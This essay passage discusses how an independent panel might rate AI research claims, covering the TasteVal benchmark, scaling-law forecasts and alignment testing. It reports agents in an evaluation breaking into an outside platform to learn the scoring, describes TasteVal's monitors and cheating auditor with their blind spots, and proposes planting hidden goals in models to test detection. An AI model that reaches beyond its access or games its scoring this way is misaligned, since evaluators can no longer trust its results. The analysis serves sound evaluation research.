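Agents that do AI research must choose experiments as well as run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' ability to choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training data and training language models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

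Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency measure compares how quickly two attempts reach the same score and does not measure how much higher the better one eventually scores. Both trends come from the same runs, so forecasters of AI progress have to decide which one matters.

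Agents can therefore already choose experiments well when a score quickly shows whether an experiment worked. This is weaker evidence about research in which the score itself is uncertain, because TasteVal's tasks are easy to verify by design. None of the published results shows whether an agent would notice that its extrapolation formula was wrong.

Other groups also can't repeat the measurement, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, with good reason, since future models could learn the answers from published tasks. In lattice QCD, publishing a calculation doesn't spoil the next one. An AI panel would probably need a trusted group to hold secret tasks and let several teams use them for tests.

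### Independence and good faith

Some scaling-law studies are independent of one another. Porian and colleagues, Pearce and Song, and Besiroglu and colleagues worked separately and used different methods to examine the same dispute. But studies in the field also have much in common, including model designs, public datasets and the same formula. Will Held, who led the Marin forecast, is one of Czech's co-authors. This overlap isn't improper, and lattice groups overlap in similar ways, but a panel would have to record it when combining results.

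Several AI agents wouldn't automatically be independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. It would be better to vary the training data, model family, code and fitting method separately. If two results disagreed, the panel could see which change caused the difference, as Porian and colleagues did.

Lattice blinds protect honest analysts from their own expectations, but most would not stop someone who wanted to look. Good faith is harder to assume with AI agents. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into an outside platform, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the scoring worked. Telling agents not to look at the answer is therefore not enough, and it has to be kept somewhere they can't reach.

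TasteVal uses several such barriers. The model that proposes experiments can't run programs or see the test scores, and two other AI systems check the messages between it and the coding agent. After each run, an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 looks for cheating, and people check every submission it flags, but no others. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5. That is reassuring, but any cheating the auditor didn't recognise would have gone unnoticed.

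### What a panel would add

AI research already has parts of this machinery. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and proposed a checklist covering the training runs, the data, the fitting method and the formula. It found analysis code for only 19 of 42 papers. Replication benchmarks such as OpenAI's PaperBench test whether agents can reproduce published machine-learning research. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research for governments.

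*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide to benchmark evaluations on which NIST asked for comments in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone isn't enough and that evaluators should also measure reliability. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, but call their findings preliminary.

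METR has separately proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents misbehave and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, The Decoder reports. All of these efforts would improve the evidence, but none rates individual results by public criteria and averages those that pass, as FLAG does.

The following table sketches how such ratings might look for one kind of result, a forecast of a large language model's loss from smaller training runs. The thresholds are illustrative, and no group has adopted them.

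| Criterion | Green star | Open green circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds (repeat runs with a different random start) | At least five at both the smallest and largest fitted sizes | At least three at one size | Single runs only |
| Tuning of the smallest models | At least 250 combinations of settings | At least 60 | Fewer, or no information |
| Range of computing in the fit | At least a factor of 1,000 | At least a factor of 100 | Less |
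| Distance beyond the largest fitted run | Up to a factor of 10 | Up to a factor of 100, or further if the same recipe has already passed a public test at that distance | Further |
| Spread of nearly equal fits, in computing | Below a factor of 1.5 | Below a factor of 4 | Larger, or no information |

The panel would exclude a forecast from the average if it had a red square, or if the team changed it after the large run had begun or refused to show the panel the code and data. The panel would rate independence separately, for the average as a whole. The average could earn a star if the forecasts came from at least two teams with different model families and training data, and a circle if one team had tested two families. With only one family, the panel would publish the forecast but not call it an average.

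The Marin forecast shows why the thresholds are hard to set. Its fitted runs spanned a factor of about 100 in compute, enough for a circle, but it predicted the result of a run with 300 times the compute of the largest one. It would have received a red square for that distance, even though it was accurate to 0.2 percent. The same recipe could now get a circle at that distance because it has passed a public test. A panel could set better limits by applying several versions of the table to old forecasts and checking which best separates good forecasts from bad.

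### Speed, secrecy and competition

FLAG publishes a report every two to three years. If the efficiency that TasteVal measures kept doubling every three months, it would double eight times in two years, and a report on particular models would be out of date before it appeared. METR works faster, but each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because its capacity is limited.

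Questions of method change more slowly. Four years passed between Kaplan's paper and the work that explained its disagreement with Hoffmann's, and the parabola method was still widely used in 2026. A panel could focus on these questions and update its ratings online.

Reruns are also much cheaper than in lattice QCD, at least for small models. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million parameters in under an hour on one processor. Trying 256 combinations of settings would take less than 256 processor hours, or about $500 at the $2 an hour that Czech and colleagues assume for an H100. Agents could do much of this work, and a panel could require another team to repeat the run before accepting a result. But rerunning small models can't show whether a law still holds at the largest scales, where only a few companies can afford the experiments.

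Those companies have reasons to keep their methods secret. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed tests of internal models, but the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in it, according to Backlist. FLAG can work from published papers because lattice groups want others to see their methods. An AI panel would miss the largest training runs if it accepted only fully public results, but readers would have to trust the panel if it accepted private evidence.

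A company could reveal somewhat less and still make a forecast checkable. Before a large run, it could publish a hash of the forecast, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Afterwards it would release the forecast and the result, without the recipe. This would prevent the company from changing its forecast later, but it could still withhold its failures, so the panel would need a list of every registered forecast, including those whose results never appeared.

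Competition is also a problem because a rating could affect a company's sales. FLAG's rule against rating one's own work would help, as would including members from universities and independent evaluators. Competition still allows some useful criticism. Frei works at Google DeepMind and several of Lourie's co-authors work at Meta, and both papers expose weaknesses in methods their own industry uses.

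### Claims with no measurable truth

Many claims about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, are harder to check than a scaling law. Anyone with access to a training run can measure its final loss, but there is no such number for whether a model would undermine human oversight in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Ten groups could agree on the answer because they had all used the same inadequate test.

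Agreement among experts is only a partial substitute. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety experiments, labeled with researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. A model that matched the labels perfectly would have learned what these researchers tend to prefer, but it might still choose experiments that fail.

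Researchers can build a known truth into a test, as the makers of sealed worlds do. For scaling laws, they can generate data from a known formula and see whether an analysis recovers it, which is how Czech and colleagues exposed the bias in the parabola method. For alignment, one team could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, mix it with models that have none, and give them all to other teams without revealing the goal. The panel could then count how often each method finds a real goal and how often it raises a false alarm.

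Such tests could measure the error rate of alignment methods, at least for planted goals. A goal that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find, or might not resemble a goal. The panel could vary how it plants the goals and hold some kinds back for later tests, but it would still have to extrapolate from planted goals to natural ones without a theory of how the error shrinks.
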